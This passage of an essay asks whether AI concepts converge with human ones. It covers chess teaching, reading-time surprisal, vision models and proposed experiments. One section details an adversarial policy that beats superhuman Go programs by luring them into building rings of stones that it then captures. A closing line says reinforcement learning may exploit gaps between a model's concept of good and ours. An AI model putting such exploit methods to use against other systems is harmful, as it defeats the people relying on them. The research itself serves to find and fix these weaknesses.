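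The study is still the best evidence that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts. It doesn't show what share they can learn, because before the grandmasters saw any concepts, a filter removed those that were hard to teach. The grandmasters were also about as well prepared as people can be. Schut and colleagues observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways, and suggest that fixed ideas about which concepts suit which positions hold people back. A concept with no familiar parts would presumably be harder to teach.

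### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Judging which groups are safe from capture is one of the most basic skills in the game. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, did this well enough to beat any human player, but it badly misjudged groups that form a ring.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the error by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could consult KataGo's network while planning its moves but could not see the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

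More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the problem.

| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

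KataGo's concept of a safe group agreed with the human one in nearly every game it had played and was worse in a case that hardly ever came up, so KataGo had not developed a better concept than ours. The example of the million plans would lead us to expect this, though here the adversary did the searching. Wang and colleagues found the error with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's many users, including professional players, had apparently not found it in three years.

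Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. People have since used it against at least five programs. If someone had measured how much these programs agree about which groups are safe, the shared mistake would have counted as agreement.

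KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the games in which KataGo trained against itself from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as before. Using a slightly different form of the trick, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version with 4,096 simulations. They think much more training against the trick might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

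They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A system that performs many tasks might have more chances to correct such an error. But Go should have been a favourable case, since KataGo trained against a strong opponent that gained by exploiting any weakness it could find.

### When better performance brings a worse fit to people

Researchers have measured both a rise and a fall in agreement between language models and people. People read surprising words more slowly. A model's *surprisal* for a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave that word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model's probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisals should predict how long people spend on each word.

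Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite within two families of language models, using five versions of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT. The better a model was at predicting text, the worse it predicted reading times. Larger models underestimated how long people take to read names. After "the foreign minister of Norway", for example, a large model might give the right surname a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of surprisal, while for most readers the probability would be closer to 1/1000, or 10 bits. Oh and Schuler think that the larger models have memorised too much.

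Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of a modern size predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, then got steadily worse. This mismatch with human readers has persisted. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites evidence that word frequency adds more to predictions of reading times as language models improve. As its title says, the models that now predict reading times best resemble n-grams, which predict each word from only the few words before it.

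This looks like Olah's curve, but the peak comes too early. Olah expected the decline to begin at around human level, and models that have read two billion tokens are far below that at most things. The decline also concerns expectations, which can differ between minds with the same concepts. For example, a diplomat and a tourist both know what a foreign minister is, but only the diplomat can guess a particular minister's name.

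Something similar may have happened in vision. Earlier work found that networks optimised to recognise objects also predicted activity in the higher visual areas of the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that such networks are becoming worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps us recognise objects, and *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the general point in its title. This evidence should carry little weight, because a network's fit to brain activity was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers, and models trained on several kinds of data generally fit the brain better than models trained on one. Still, the reading-time and visual cortex results together make it hard to believe that fit to people simply grows with performance.

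### What researchers could test now

Similarity scores, probes and steering all require access to a model's internal vectors, so most studies of convergence have used models with public weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. None of the main studies examines the internals of the closed frontier systems of 2026. Outsiders can question those systems and compare their answers with people's, as Du and colleagues did with two older closed models, but this doesn't show which concepts the answers depend on. Even among open models, agreement between language and vision has recently grown less than expected from the earlier trend. Nobody can yet say from direct measurement whether the most capable general-purpose systems have become more humanlike internally or less so.

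KataGo would be a good place to start because its developers publish versions from its whole training history. Researchers could probe every version for whether a group is safe, using both ordinary groups and rings, and get the labels by playing the positions to the end. They could then change the activations along the direction the probe finds and check whether KataGo defends a different group. This would test whether KataGo uses the information, as well as whether a probe can read it. Layer 26 is a likely place to look. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, with a closed ring in only one of them, and found that the network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26.

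One gap in the chess evidence is that McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero on positions from human games. Researchers could repeat the work with an open program of the same type, such as Lc0, using positions from the program's own games, which people might never reach. If probes can detect king safety in positions from human games but not in those, the concept has persisted only in the kinds of positions people already reach. The grandmaster study needs a comparison group that practises without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. It also needs to include some concepts that failed the teachability filter.

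For moral concepts, the most useful measurement would be how hard it is to find a serious disagreement between a model and people. Researchers could take language models of several sizes from one family, fit a probe for "dishonest" in each, and give an automated search 10,000 attempts to write a case that the probe and a panel of people judge differently. If the search found 200 such cases in the smallest model and 5 in the largest, the concept would be getting more robust with capability, provided the 5 were no more serious than the 200. If it found more cases in the largest model than in the smallest, better agreement on ordinary text would offer little reassurance.

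Companies that build closed models could run the same search on them and publish the counts without releasing weights. They could also run it on one model before and after reinforcement learning, which Kulveit expects to exploit the gaps between a model's concept of good and ours.
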